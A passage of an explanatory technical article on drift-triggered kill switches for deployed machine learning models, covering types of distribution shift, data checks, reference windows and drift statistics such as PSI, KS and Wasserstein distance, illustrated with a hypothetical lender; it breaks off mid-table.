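# Drift-triggered kill switches: halting a deployed model when its inputs leave the training regime

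## What a drift-triggered kill switch is

A drift-triggered kill switch is a safeguard for a deployed machine learning model. At set intervals, it compares the model's inputs with the data used to train and validate the model. When the difference passes a preset limit, the system stops acting on the model's output, and a fallback, such as a simple rule, an older model or a person, takes over until the model is fit to use again.

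Kill switches are older than machine learning. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise et al., 2026) cites the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. In a plant, the hazard can often be measured directly, for example as the pressure in a vessel. A model in a bank or a hospital has no equivalent measurement, so the kill switch relies on drift, meaning any change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives. Much of the method's difficulty arises because drift is an imperfect substitute for measuring the hazard directly.

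### Why a model can fail without an error message

A conventional program that receives text where it expects a number will usually stop or raise a warning. Machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, *Failing Loudly*, 2018). This is because a trained model is a formula whose coefficients come from past data, and it returns a value for any input of the right shape, even if that data contained nothing similar.

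A hypothetical lender uses a model that reads 20 features (input variables such as income, age, existing debt and months in the current job) from each loan application and estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The lender trained the model on 100,000 past applications. It now scores 1,000 new ones a day and approves, without human review, every applicant whose estimated probability of default is low enough. The model's training regime is the range and mix of inputs on which the lender trained it and showed that it worked. Now suppose a partner website begins to send monthly incomes in the field meant for annual ones. Each number is still a valid entry, so the model still returns a probability for every application, but many of those probabilities are nonsense.

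The lender's ordinary software monitoring would show a healthy service. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found operational measures such as response time, throughput, uptime and failed requests. A service can do well on all of these while returning wrong probabilities. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. It lists detecting drift among the open challenges.

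Comparing a model's predictions with the true outcomes, called labels, would show whether it still works, but labels arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical cases: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a default shows up months after the decision to lend. If the invented lender needs a year to tell a bad loan from a good one, it will have scored 365,000 applications before it has complete results for the first day's loans. It will never learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

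Hospitals have the same problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes clinical labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" and warns that significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice a decline. It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

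The main reason to monitor a model's inputs is convenience, since they are available immediately and outcomes are not. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners use input drift as a proxy for lost accuracy even though the two correlate only weakly.

### What can drift, and what an input monitor measures

Write X for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. The data a model meets follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of features and outcome, and this splits into two factors:

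P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, such as how many applicants are young, salaried or in debt. P(Y|X) is the relation between inputs and outcomes, meaning how often applicants with given features default. An input monitor measures only P(X), not P(Y|X), which is what the lender's model estimates.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-testing toolkit, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on pictures taken in clear daylight and then used in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, but the training data contained few pictures of trucks in fog.

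Label shift is easier to define by splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(X|Y) P(Y). The share of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while P(X|Y) stays the same, so cases with a given outcome look as they did before. In an example from Dolin and colleagues, more patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). New medical guidelines can cause it, since a patient with the same test results may now receive a different diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term for cases where P(X) does not change. Leest and colleagues apply it to any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. This broader definition suits a deployed model better, because real shifts rarely affect only one of the two.

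A simplified version of the lender example, with one feature, shows how differently the three appear in monitoring. Suppose 20% of the training applicants were self-employed, and 10% of the self-employed defaulted, compared with 4% of the salaried.

| | Share self-employed | Default rate, self-employed | Default rate, salaried | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5.2% |
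| Covariate shift: more self-employed applicants | 50% | 10% | 4% | 7.0% |
| Label shift: defaults double overall | 21% | 19% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Concept shift: salaried defaults double | 20% | 10% | 8% | 8.4% |

An input monitor measures only the first column of figures. That column changes most under covariate shift, where a model that had learned the rates of 10% and 4% would still be right. However, the model may have learned the 10% rate badly from too few self-employed applicants, and this is how covariate shift usually causes errors. Under label shift, the model's estimates are about half what they should be for both groups, yet the share of self-employed applicants rises by only one percentage point. Chance alone moves that share by about 1.3 points in a typical day's 1,000 applications. Under concept shift, the column does not change at all. With 20 features, a label shift might be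 easier to detect, but no number of features will reveal a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

The vocabulary is not settled. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines data drift as a change in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs, whereas *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) reserves "drift" on its own for a change in P(Y|X). Two teams that both report detecting drift can therefore be measuring different factors of the equation.

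Recorded inputs can also change because of a data fault, even when the world has not changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. A fall in recorded listening may mean that people are listening less and more of them will leave. It may instead mean that a failed join between two database tables has filled the column with zeros, so the predictions are wrong although nobody's behaviour has changed. The lender's monthly incomes are a fault of this sort. The first case calls for retraining or recalibrating the model and the second for repairing the pipeline, but the size of the drift is not enough to determine which is needed.

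### A changed crowd and a single odd case

Drift is a property of many cases taken together. To measure it, the lender collects a window, the batch of recent inputs used in one check, which here is the day's 1,000 applications. Suppose students made up 5% of the training data but make up 60% of today's window. The mix of applicants has changed, although no single application is unusual, since the training data included 5,000 students. Suppose instead that one applicant enters an income of 40 million. Nothing in the training data resembles that application and the model's score for it is worthless, but the daily check will still pass because one case in 1,000 can change any share in the window by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

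Out-of-distribution detection is a separate task that scores each input by itself to find individual strange ones. When it flags a loan application, the lender would normally send that application to a loan officer and leave the model running. DataEval treats the two kinds of check as complementary, with neither sufficient alone, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests on batches cannot determine whether a given sample lies outside the training distribution.

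A drift-triggered kill switch checks inputs in windows, so it always trips a little late. If the lender runs its check at the close of business, it has already acted on up to 1,000 of that day's scores by the time the switch trips.

### The five parts

The switch needs reference data, a drift statistic, a threshold, a halt with a fallback, and a restart rule. The lender compares live inputs with its reference data, the 100,000 training applications. The drift statistic, computed daily, measures how far that day's 1,000 applications are from the reference data. The switch trips when the statistic reaches the threshold. During a halt, the lender stops acting on the model's scores and falls back on loan officers or an older scorecard with fewer features. The restart rule states in advance the conditions for resuming the model, for instance that somebody has found the cause and that scores computed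 in the background have looked normal for several days.

Published designs tend to have only some of these parts. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design that comes close. During training, the system stores a statistical profile of each class of data. In use, it collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer until there are enough for a reliable comparison, then measures their distance from the stored profiles. The system carries on if the distance is small, and switches to an alternative method or notifies a human operator if it is large. In a self-driving car, it could ask the driver to take over.

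The car, however, is only an illustration. The published benchmark tests use small synthetic datasets, and a further case study uses simulated network traffic. They examine how well the distance predicts accuracy, and it does not always predict it well. On one synthetic dataset, a simple linear classifier got 51% of cases right in its worst test fold, while one of the standard distance measures implied 77%. *Keep your Distance* (2022), a follow-up meant to supply a threshold, notes that SafeML gave neither an explicit one nor a systematic way to find it. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

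*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) has a section on "drift detection and kill-switch" and sets out a restart rule. It deals with chains of language-model agents in which one step may start early, based on a guess about the previous step's output. When the evidence indicates, for a set number of decisions in a row, that guessing on a particular link is no longer worthwhile, the software disables it there without waiting for human approval. Guessing stays disabled on that link until a fresh trial run in shadow mode, in which the system makes guesses but does not act on them.

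This halt is also automatic, but it operates under easier conditions than the lender's. It triggers on the success rate of the guesses. Whether a guess succeeded is known once the earlier step finishes, so the system doesn't need to rely on input drift. Halting also causes little disruption because the workflow just runs its steps in order, whereas someone has to decide 1,000 loans a day when the lender halts its model.

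### Alerts, retraining and the stop button

Most published drift monitors respond to drift with a message or a new model. Naveed and colleagues compared dozens of monitoring tools and recorded which ones offer alerts, dashboards and log processing, but they don't list halting the model as a capability. Sadeghian and colleagues define an alert as logging the event and escalating it while the current model keeps serving. If the lender's monitor sends an alert on a Friday evening, the model may keep approving loans all weekend.

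Automatic retraining also leaves a model making the decisions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a typical system, which averages the drift of the individual features into one signal. The system uses that signal, together with signs of lost reliability, to trigger recalibration of the model's probabilities or, in severe cases, full retraining. Labels arrive late for the lender, which cannot retrain on this month's applicants until it knows which of them repaid. If a data fault caused the drift, retraining also fits the model to the corrupted data.

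Sadeghian and colleagues built their framework partly to avoid that problem. Besides retraining, it can raise an alert or roll back to the previous version, but it never takes the model out of service. Its "hold" states suspend retraining while the model keeps making predictions, even on inputs the system has flagged as corrupt. A halt, by contrast, requires no labels and stops the model's decisions.

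Some designs include something like a halt as a last resort. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), a proposal for managing mobile networks, describes a sequence of responses to sustained drift. The system first recalibrates the input statistics, then fine-tunes the model on recent data, then swaps in another registered model. It falls back on a rule-based safety policy only when no substitute exists. In the paper's emulation, the detector only records that it fired, and the paper leaves the choice of test, threshold and window length to a deployment study.

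A stop button can also shut off the same model completely, but a person has to press it. The University of Michigan's hospital paused a sepsis-warning model this way in 2020, and some current legal proposals for AI kill switches would let government officials give the order. People know things that no distance measure captures. The lender's marketing manager, for example, knows that a student campaign began on Monday. But people also have to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when a model fails silently. The drift-triggered switch does not depend on anyone noticing, so it will trip on the night the income field breaks, but it may well trip on the first night of the student campaign too.

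## Choosing what to watch and what to compare it with

### Plain data checks

A drift statistic is a slow way to find a broken data feed, and broken feeds are common. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online retailers. Data faults were the main kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team took a few months to notice that a filter it had written was discarding a quarter of its data.

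The lender can test for many such faults record by record, without any statistics. An age must lie between 18 and 100, a required field must not be empty, and a currency code must come from a known list. A record that fails goes to a loan officer. If more than, say, 2% of a day's records fail, the lender has grounds to halt the model before computing any drift. These checks should run first, because a drift statistic computed on a half-empty column mostly reflects the fault rather than the applicants.

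A monitor should count missing values before the pipeline fills them in. Pipelines usually do this before the model reads the data, often using the training average. If half the incomes go missing and the pipeline fills them this way, the average income hardly changes, and a later count of missing values is zero. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) describes a rule against hiding missing values behind placeholder constants.

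Range checks often miss values in the wrong units. For example, if the lender's partner website sends a monthly income of 3,000 where the model expects an annual one, the value passes because 3,000 is also a possible annual income. A check across fields, such as flagging rent payments larger than the stated income, is more likely to catch the error. Comparing each partner's median income with its median from the previous month is also more likely to catch it.

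A stale feed is even harder to detect, because every value in it was once correct. Suppose the table of applicants' existing debts stops refreshing on 1 March. In April the model still reads February's debts, and their distribution may closely match the reference data, in which case only the table's age would reveal the fault. Leest and colleagues, in their 2026 work on testing models under shift, list six pipeline faults and the record that would expose each one.

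| Fault | What to record |
|---|---|
| One field goes missing more often | Whether the field was empty before the pipeline filled it |
| A join between two tables fails and empties a group of fields | Whether the join succeeded for each case |
| The pipeline serves an old snapshot of a table | The age of the snapshot |
| A live stream of events falls behind | The gap between the prediction and the latest event processed |
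| A lookup changes, so the same payment code maps to another payment type | The source value beside the resulting feature |
| A new pipeline version computes features differently | The version number |

The size of a fault is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join may empty a whole group of columns with little effect on the model, while a short delay in another feature may do real damage.

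It also matters where the checks run. A feature exists both in a stored table and in the list of values the model receives, and in the focus groups some faults in the serving software appeared only in the list. *Data Quality Monitoring in Feast 0.64* (Yejare, Kathole and Arceo) describes an open-source feature store (a system that supplies the same features for training and for live use) that computes statistics for both the table and the list. If the two sets of statistics differ for the same applicants on the same day, the pipeline is at fault, since a change in the applicants would appear in both.

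### Data validation at large companies

The usual starting point is a Google paper, *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019), which argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy, and that companies should treat data as a production asset. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation learns a schema, which describes the types and values each field may take, and flags data that break it. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes Amazon's tool, which profiles large datasets and suggests such constraints automatically.

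Engineers at Uber reviewed past data incidents and counted how many each kind of monitor would have caught. According to Uber's *D3: An Automated System to Detect Data Drifts*, tests for drift in the values of single columns could have detected almost 50%. In a separate account of its wider data quality platform, Uber reported covering more than 2,000 critical datasets and detecting around 90% of incidents. Both percentages leave out faults that nobody discovered.

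By 2025 Uber's machine learning platform was serving more than 15 million predictions a second at peak, across over 400 active uses. Its monitoring software tracks missing values, tests features for drift and checks that live features match the ones used offline. Uber reports that problems which once lingered for days now surface within hours. During a gradual rollout, the system automatically returns to the previous model if error rates, response times or processor use get too high. Drift can trigger an alert, and in high-risk cases the platform can block the promotion of a new model until someone resolves the problem. But Uber does not describe taking a live model out of service in response to input drift.

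There is little independent evidence of how well these monitoring methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

### Features, representations or scores

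Once the data pass the plain checks, the lender has to decide what the drift statistic will measure. Comparing the 20 raw features one at a time shows which column's distribution changed, but it misses changes in the relationships between columns. Suppose a faulty join shifts the income column down by one row, so that every applicant receives a stranger's income. The column still holds the same incomes, so it passes its check, as do the other 19, although most of the scores are now wrong. Comparing all 20 features jointly could catch this, but Dolin and colleagues warn that such tests need larger samples and can lose power as the number of features grows.

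Comparing features one at a time also treats them all as equally important. The lender could instead multiply each feature's drift by its importance to the model, which should prevent some pointless halts. But importance is an average over the training data. A bankruptcy flag that applies to one applicant in 200 may rank near the bottom, even though it decides the outcome for that applicant. If a fault switches the flag on for everyone, the model may refuse every applicant while the weighted statistic barely rises.

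A version that takes more computation avoids this by recomputing, on live data, how much each feature contributes to the predictions, so the flag's contribution would jump. Naveed and colleagues found that few sources describe monitoring feature contributions, compared with plain feature drift.

For images, sound and text, raw inputs are close to useless for monitoring, because the brightness of a single pixel, for example, means almost nothing by itself. Teams can instead monitor an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Similar inputs get similar lists. Fog would change the embeddings of a vehicle detector's pictures even if no single pixel looked unusual. An embedding may also reveal the shifted income column, provided the network has learned which incomes go with which jobs.

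An embedding monitor will miss changes in anything the network learned to ignore, though. Retraining the network also changes all the embeddings, so the team must recompute its reference data each time. In the 2026 review, comparing embeddings was among the less used ways of detecting a problem. Uber's newer models rely more on embeddings, and the company thinks statistical drift detection will no longer be enough for them, so it expects to need tools that detect changes in what inputs mean.

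The last candidate is the model's own output, which was the main signal teams watched in six of the seven focus group sessions. It is only one number per case, and changes in features the model ignores don't affect it. One team expected about 5% of predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model.

Like any input monitor, a score monitor cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because a fixed model's score distribution depends only on P(X). A score monitor can also miss input changes whose effects on the score cancel out, as when incomes and debts rise together and the estimated risk stays the same.

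Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested the limit of detecting drift without labels by injecting known kinds of drift into about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but never detected concept shift that left the features unchanged.

A financial technology team in the focus groups treated a shift as important only when several signals moved at once, such as a feature's rate of missing values and the distribution of scores. The team got fewer false alarms, but this rule misses faults that show up in only one signal. The lender could reasonably halt the model when a data check fails, or when the scores and an important feature both move by a large amount, and send everything else to staff as an alert.

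### Fixed and rolling references

The training set is the natural reference for live inputs because it is large and mostly defines the training regime, but it can mislead in two ways. First, teams often rebalance training data. A lender may keep every default but only a fraction of the repaid loans, so that the model has enough defaults to learn from, and live applications then differ from the training set on the first day. Second, models tend to give more confident scores on cases they trained on than on new ones, so a lender that monitors scores can see a difference even when the inputs haven't drifted.

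A held-out validation set avoids the second problem because the model did not train on it, and it avoids the first if the lender leaves it unbalanced. The lender also measured the model's accuracy on this set, so it fits the purpose of the switch better, although it is a smaller sample.

The third option is a recent period in which outcomes confirmed that the model was working. How recent it can be depends on how soon the labels arrive. The music-streaming service from the previous section has to wait about a month after a subscription expires to find out whether the customer left, but the lender's latest confirmed period is always at least a year old.

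Software's default baselines deserve some suspicion because the model may not have done well on the data they record. Feast, for example, can compute a baseline automatically when a team registers a group of features, or use a period the team picks. The automatic baseline records whatever the data looked like that day.

All of these references stay fixed until someone replaces them. A rolling reference updates automatically, so each week's inputs are compared with the previous week's. It never goes out of date and is good at detecting sudden breaks, but it is bad at detecting slow drift because each week's drift becomes part of the next week's reference.

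Suppose the average loan request was 10,000 in the training data and rises by 1% a week.

| Week | Average request | Change from the week before | Change from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 13 | 11,381 | 1% | 13.8% |
| 26 | 12,953 | 1% | 29.5% |
| 52 | 16,777 | 1% | 67.8% |

If the switch trips at a 5% change, it trips in week 5 with the fixed reference and never with the rolling one. A tighter limit would not help the rolling comparison much. If individual requests have a standard deviation of 5,000 and the lender receives 7,000 a week, chance alone typically moves the difference between two weekly averages by about 85, nearly as much as the drift of 100.

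If a feature grows at a rate r per week and the reference always trails by L weeks, the measured change is (1 + r)^L − 1, however long the drift has lasted. With a 13-week lag, the measured change here would stay at 13.8%, enough to trip the switch. But the switch would miss growth slower than about 0.4% a week, even though 0.4% a week adds up to more than 20% in a year. Someone who supplies a model's inputs could exploit a rolling reference by changing those inputs gradually.

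The fixed reference should therefore control the kill switch, while a rolling reference alerts staff to sudden breaks. The lender should replace the fixed reference only when outcomes have shown that the model works on the newer data. Replacing it after every unwelcome halt would turn it into a rolling reference updated at irregular intervals.

### Seasons and window length

A participant in the focus groups said of metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Suppose seasonal workers make up 4% of the lender's applicants from January to November and 16% in December. If monthly volumes are equal, the yearly average is 5%, and an ordinary December is 11 points above it. The lender could raise its limit to 12 points to avoid halting the model every December, but then a jump from 4% to 16% in June wouldn't trigger a halt either.

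Comparing December with the previous December removes most of the problem. Year-on-year comparison requires at least a year of history, and the lender has to match holidays such as Easter and Ramadan by event rather than date. The measured difference also includes a year of ordinary growth. If the previous December was abnormal, the lender has only an unreliable reference to compare with.

Another approach is to keep several references, perhaps one for ordinary weeks, one for December and one for student campaigns. The date should determine which one applies. If the switch accepts a window that resembles any of the references, it will miss a fault in June that makes the inputs look like December's. The lender also needs evidence that the model works in each period that has its own reference. Without that evidence, adding a reference only stops the switch from responding to that period's drift.

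Windows can close after a set time or after a set number of cases. Suppose the lender gets 1,200 applications on a weekday and 500 on a Saturday or Sunday. With daily windows, random variation in the 20% share of self-employed applicants is about 1.2 percentage points on a weekday and 1.8 on a weekend day, so the same limit produces more false halts at weekends. Windows of exactly 1,000 applications all have the same amount of noise, but each takes two days to fill at the weekend. If the feed stops, the window never fills, so the check never runs.

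A simple remedy is to close the window at 1,000 applications or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. This remedy also adjusts the limit for the number of cases in the window and adds a separate alarm for low volume. One of the e-commerce teams in the focus groups found an empty upstream feature only because its model's throughput had dropped.

Long windows average out noise and short ones react sooner, so it makes sense to run more than one length. Yejare and colleagues describe computing statistics daily, weekly, fortnightly, monthly and quarterly. Hourly checks would suit the lender's income fault, and monthly checks would suit the slow rise in loan requests.

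### Subgroups hidden in an average

Suppose the partner website that sends monthly incomes supplies 5% of the applications, 50 a day, and that incomes average 36,000 for every source. When the partner's average drops to 3,000, the overall average drops to 34,350. That is a fall of 4.6%, which does not trip a 5% limit. The partner's average has fallen by 92%, which would trip the same limit if it were measured separately.

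Groups can also change in opposite directions and leave the total unchanged. After one shift in scores, a financial technology team found more false positives in some subgroups and more false negatives in others. The change in every group was an early hint of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an upstream outage. If only one country had changed, a local holiday would have been a more likely explanation.

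Teams in four of the seven focus groups split their metrics by segments such as country or type of customer. Uber splits them by region and by the service that calls the model. The most useful variable to split by may not be one of the model's inputs. For example, the lender's model has no feature for the partner website, but splitting by website isolates the fault. For clinical monitoring, Dolin and colleagues keep a second set of patient variables, outside the model's inputs, to identify which groups a change affects.

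Splitting applications into smaller groups makes each group's average noisier. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, chance alone moves the average of 50 applications by about 8%, so the partner needs a looser limit than the lender as a whole. Checking twenty features for each of ten partners also means 200 comparisons a day, which makes a false halt more likely. The lender would do better to choose a few groups where a fault or a bad decision is most likely.

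### Inputs that the model changes itself

Some drift comes from the model's own decisions. Suppose the new model approves more people than the old scorecard did, and 30% of applicants are returning customers. If each returning customer now carries an extra 5,000 of debt from an earlier approval, average existing debt across all applicants rises by 1,500. The monitor will correctly report this as drift, but no outside event explains it. The drift may still be harmful, since the model was trained on customers who had borrowed less.

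Some refused applicants also react by trying again the next day with a smaller request. If the lender counts every attempt, the average request falls even though the same people want the same amount of money. Counting each applicant once per window removes that effect.

A team can separate the model's influence from outside change by withholding the model's decisions from a small random group. One financial technology team in the focus groups does this with what it calls control traffic, cases where the model makes predictions but the system does not act on them. The lender could assign 5% of customers at random to loan officers for a year. If returning customers' debts then rise by 15% where the model decides and by 2% where officers do, most of the rise comes from the model. Two teams in the focus groups said that regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding the model's intervention.

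The model's decisions also shape the reference data. If that data includes only applicants with confirmed outcomes, it leaves out everyone who was refused. Comparing it with the live stream, which includes everyone who applies, would show a large drift even when the applicant pool hasn't changed. The lender has to save the inputs of refused applicants too and include them in the reference data.

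## Turning the comparison into a number

Once the lender has a window and a reference, it has to choose a drift statistic. The usual statistics respond to different kinds of change, so the same day's applications can be far over the limit on one and well under it on another.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). To compute it for income, the lender cuts the reference incomes into bins, here five bins with 20% of the reference applicants in each, and counts how many of today's applicants fall into each bin. If q is a bin's share of the reference data and p is its share of the window, then

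PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every changed bin adds to the total, and a gain in one bin cannot cancel a loss in another. Suppose today's bins hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of applicants.

| Income bin | Reference share | Live share | PSI term | Reference, running total | Live, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
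| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The terms add up to a PSI of about 0.135. A common limit is 0.2, so the switch would not trip.

PSI doesn't depend on the order of the bins. If the live shares were 15%, 30%, 10%, 25% and 20%, PSI would still be 0.135, although the average income would hardly have moved. PSI also doesn't change when values move within a bin. If everyone in the top bin began to report ten times their real income, they would all stay in the top bin.

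PSI becomes infinite when a bin has cases in one sample and none in the other, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Software avoids this in ways that change the result. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for spotting anomalies at sea, gives every bin a minimum share of one in a million. If a bin that held 1% of the reference data empties, it adds 0.092 to PSI. With a minimum of one in ten thousand, it would add 0.046. The version of the formula in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the term for an empty live bin, so the loss of a whole group adds nothing to PSI.

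*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, when some bins are small. This measure compares each sample with the average of the two, so it stays finite when a bin is empty.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

The last three columns of the table give the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Write F(x) for the share of applicants whose income is x or less. The KS distance is the largest gap between the live and reference versions of F:

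D = max over x of |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here D is 0.15, because 60% of the reference applicants fall in the bottom three bins and only 45% of today's do. With n reference cases and m live ones, the usual 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). For 100,000 and 1,000 applications that comes to 0.043, so today's distance is more than three times the limit. (The formula assumes continuous data. With binned data it is somewhat cautious, which only strengthens the result.)

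KS works on raw values without bins, but the values must have an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of how a customer applied, which could be in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These four have no natural order, so the KS distance depends on the one the lender picks, while PSI is the same in any order.

KS is also weak at detecting changes that affect few people. If 3% of applicants change, D can move by at most 0.03, however extreme the new values are. Dolin and colleagues suggest using the Anderson-Darling test when rare cases matter most, because it gives more weight to the tails.

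### Size and evidence

On the same table, the PSI limit would keep the model running and the KS limit would halt it. The PSI limit of 0.2 is a judgement about how large a change must be to matter, and it is the same for any sample size. The KS critical value is the distance that chance alone would exceed in 5% of windows if nothing had changed, and it shrinks as the samples grow. With the lender's numbers, chance would produce a distance as large as 0.15 less than once in a billion billion windows, so the change is real. The KS test doesn't show whether the change is large enough to matter.

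The disagreement has little to do with the formulas, since PSI can also be used as a significance test. Ba, building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, multiplies PSI by nm/(n + m) and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. For the lender, the result is 134, against a 5% critical value of 9.5. This test would set the limit for PSI at about 0.01, a twentieth of the customary one. If the window held only 40 applications with the same shares, the critical values would rise to about 0.24 for PSI and 0.21 for KS, and neither test would detect a shift.

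Statistical evidence that inputs have changed is a poor reason on its own to halt a model, because a large sample can make even a tiny change significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers, the first 50% men and the later one 50.5%. The KS test detects the change with a p-value of 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001. If a lender with many customers halted its model on p-values, the model would rarely run.

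A fixed limit on the size of the drift, by contrast, fails in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several set-ups. With ten bins, 50 cases and no drift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples, but with 200 cases it practically never did. They also object that when the true PSI is 0.1, large samples almost never reach 0.25. That criticism is less convincing, because anyone who sets a limit of 0.25 has chosen to tolerate a PSI of 0.1.

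*Harbormaster* combines the two ideas by marking a feature as drifted when PSI is at least 0.25, or when PSI is at least 0.1 and the KS p-value is below 0.05. Today's applications would count as drifted under the second condition. But the p-value check adds less protection than it seems to, because in large windows almost any PSI above 0.1 comes with a tiny p-value, and in very small windows noise can push PSI past 0.25, where the rule doesn't use the p-value.

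Potgieter and colleagues solve this more neatly by testing whether the change is larger than a stated tolerance. They add up (p − q)²/q over the bins, which gives 0.125 for the lender, and multiply by 1,000 applications to get 125. If the lender tolerates a change of up to five percentage points in any bin, the 5% critical value is about 80, so the data show a change beyond the tolerance. They don't show one if the lender tolerates ten points. The lender still has to choose the tolerance, but it can picture a change in percentage points.

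Other measures of size have their own rules of thumb, and these don't agree either. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average effect size with a limit of 0.1. On the lender's table it is 0.15, which counts as a change of practical importance, yet PSI is well under 0.2. They also suggest the overlap, found by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here it is 85%, a figure a loan officer can understand without training in statistics.

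### Where the limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 came from

The earliest source for PSI that Potgieter and colleagues could find is Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In an example, Lewis suggested that a value under 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and one over 0.25 signals a substantial change and may mean rebuilding the scorecard. Two widely read textbooks on credit risk repeated these thresholds but hinted that they were arbitrary. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use the thresholds without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes.

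The 0.2 threshold seems to be a later variant. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one, and Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, calls 0.2 the standard industry setting without citing a source. Minitab sensibly tells users to adjust the limits to how well the model performs. It also warns that PSI tends to rise with sample size, but for a stable population the average PSI falls as the samples grow, because it is roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples.

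Lewis was describing a review in which people would look for the cause and perhaps build a new scorecard. Nothing in the history of 0.2 or 0.25 suggests that either is the right threshold for stopping a model automatically.

### The Wasserstein distance

Neither PSI nor KS registers how far the values have moved. The Wasserstein distance does. For a single feature it is the whole area between the two running-total curves:

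W = ∫ |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance incomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gaps in the table add up to 0.5, so if each of the five income bins is 10,000 wide, W is roughly 5,000.

The partner website described earlier supplies 5% of applications and sends incomes of 3,000 where it should send 36,000. This error can raise KS by no more than 0.05, and the limit would be the same if the incomes arrived as 3. The Wasserstein distance is 5% of 33,000, or 1,650, and it grows with the size of the error.

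The drawback is that one absurd value can dominate the distance. If one applicant out of 1,000 enters an income of 40 million, the distance grows by about 40,000, far more than the broken feed adds, while KS moves by 0.001. So the lender should remove or cap impossible values before computing the distance.

The distance is also in the feature's units, so incomes in euros would dominate ages in years if the lender averaged across features. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) uses a normalised version with a limit of 5%, and lets features have different weights. Measuring each feature separately helps whoever has to find a fault, and the paper doesn't use joint measures partly because they make it harder to see which feature drifted.

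### When only the combination has changed

All three statistics are computed on one feature at a time, so they can miss some kinds of drift. Suppose the lender sorts applicants by income and by requested loan size.

| Applicants | Reference | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, small loan | 40% | 10% |
| Low income, large loan | 10% | 40% |
| High income, small loan | 10% | 40% |
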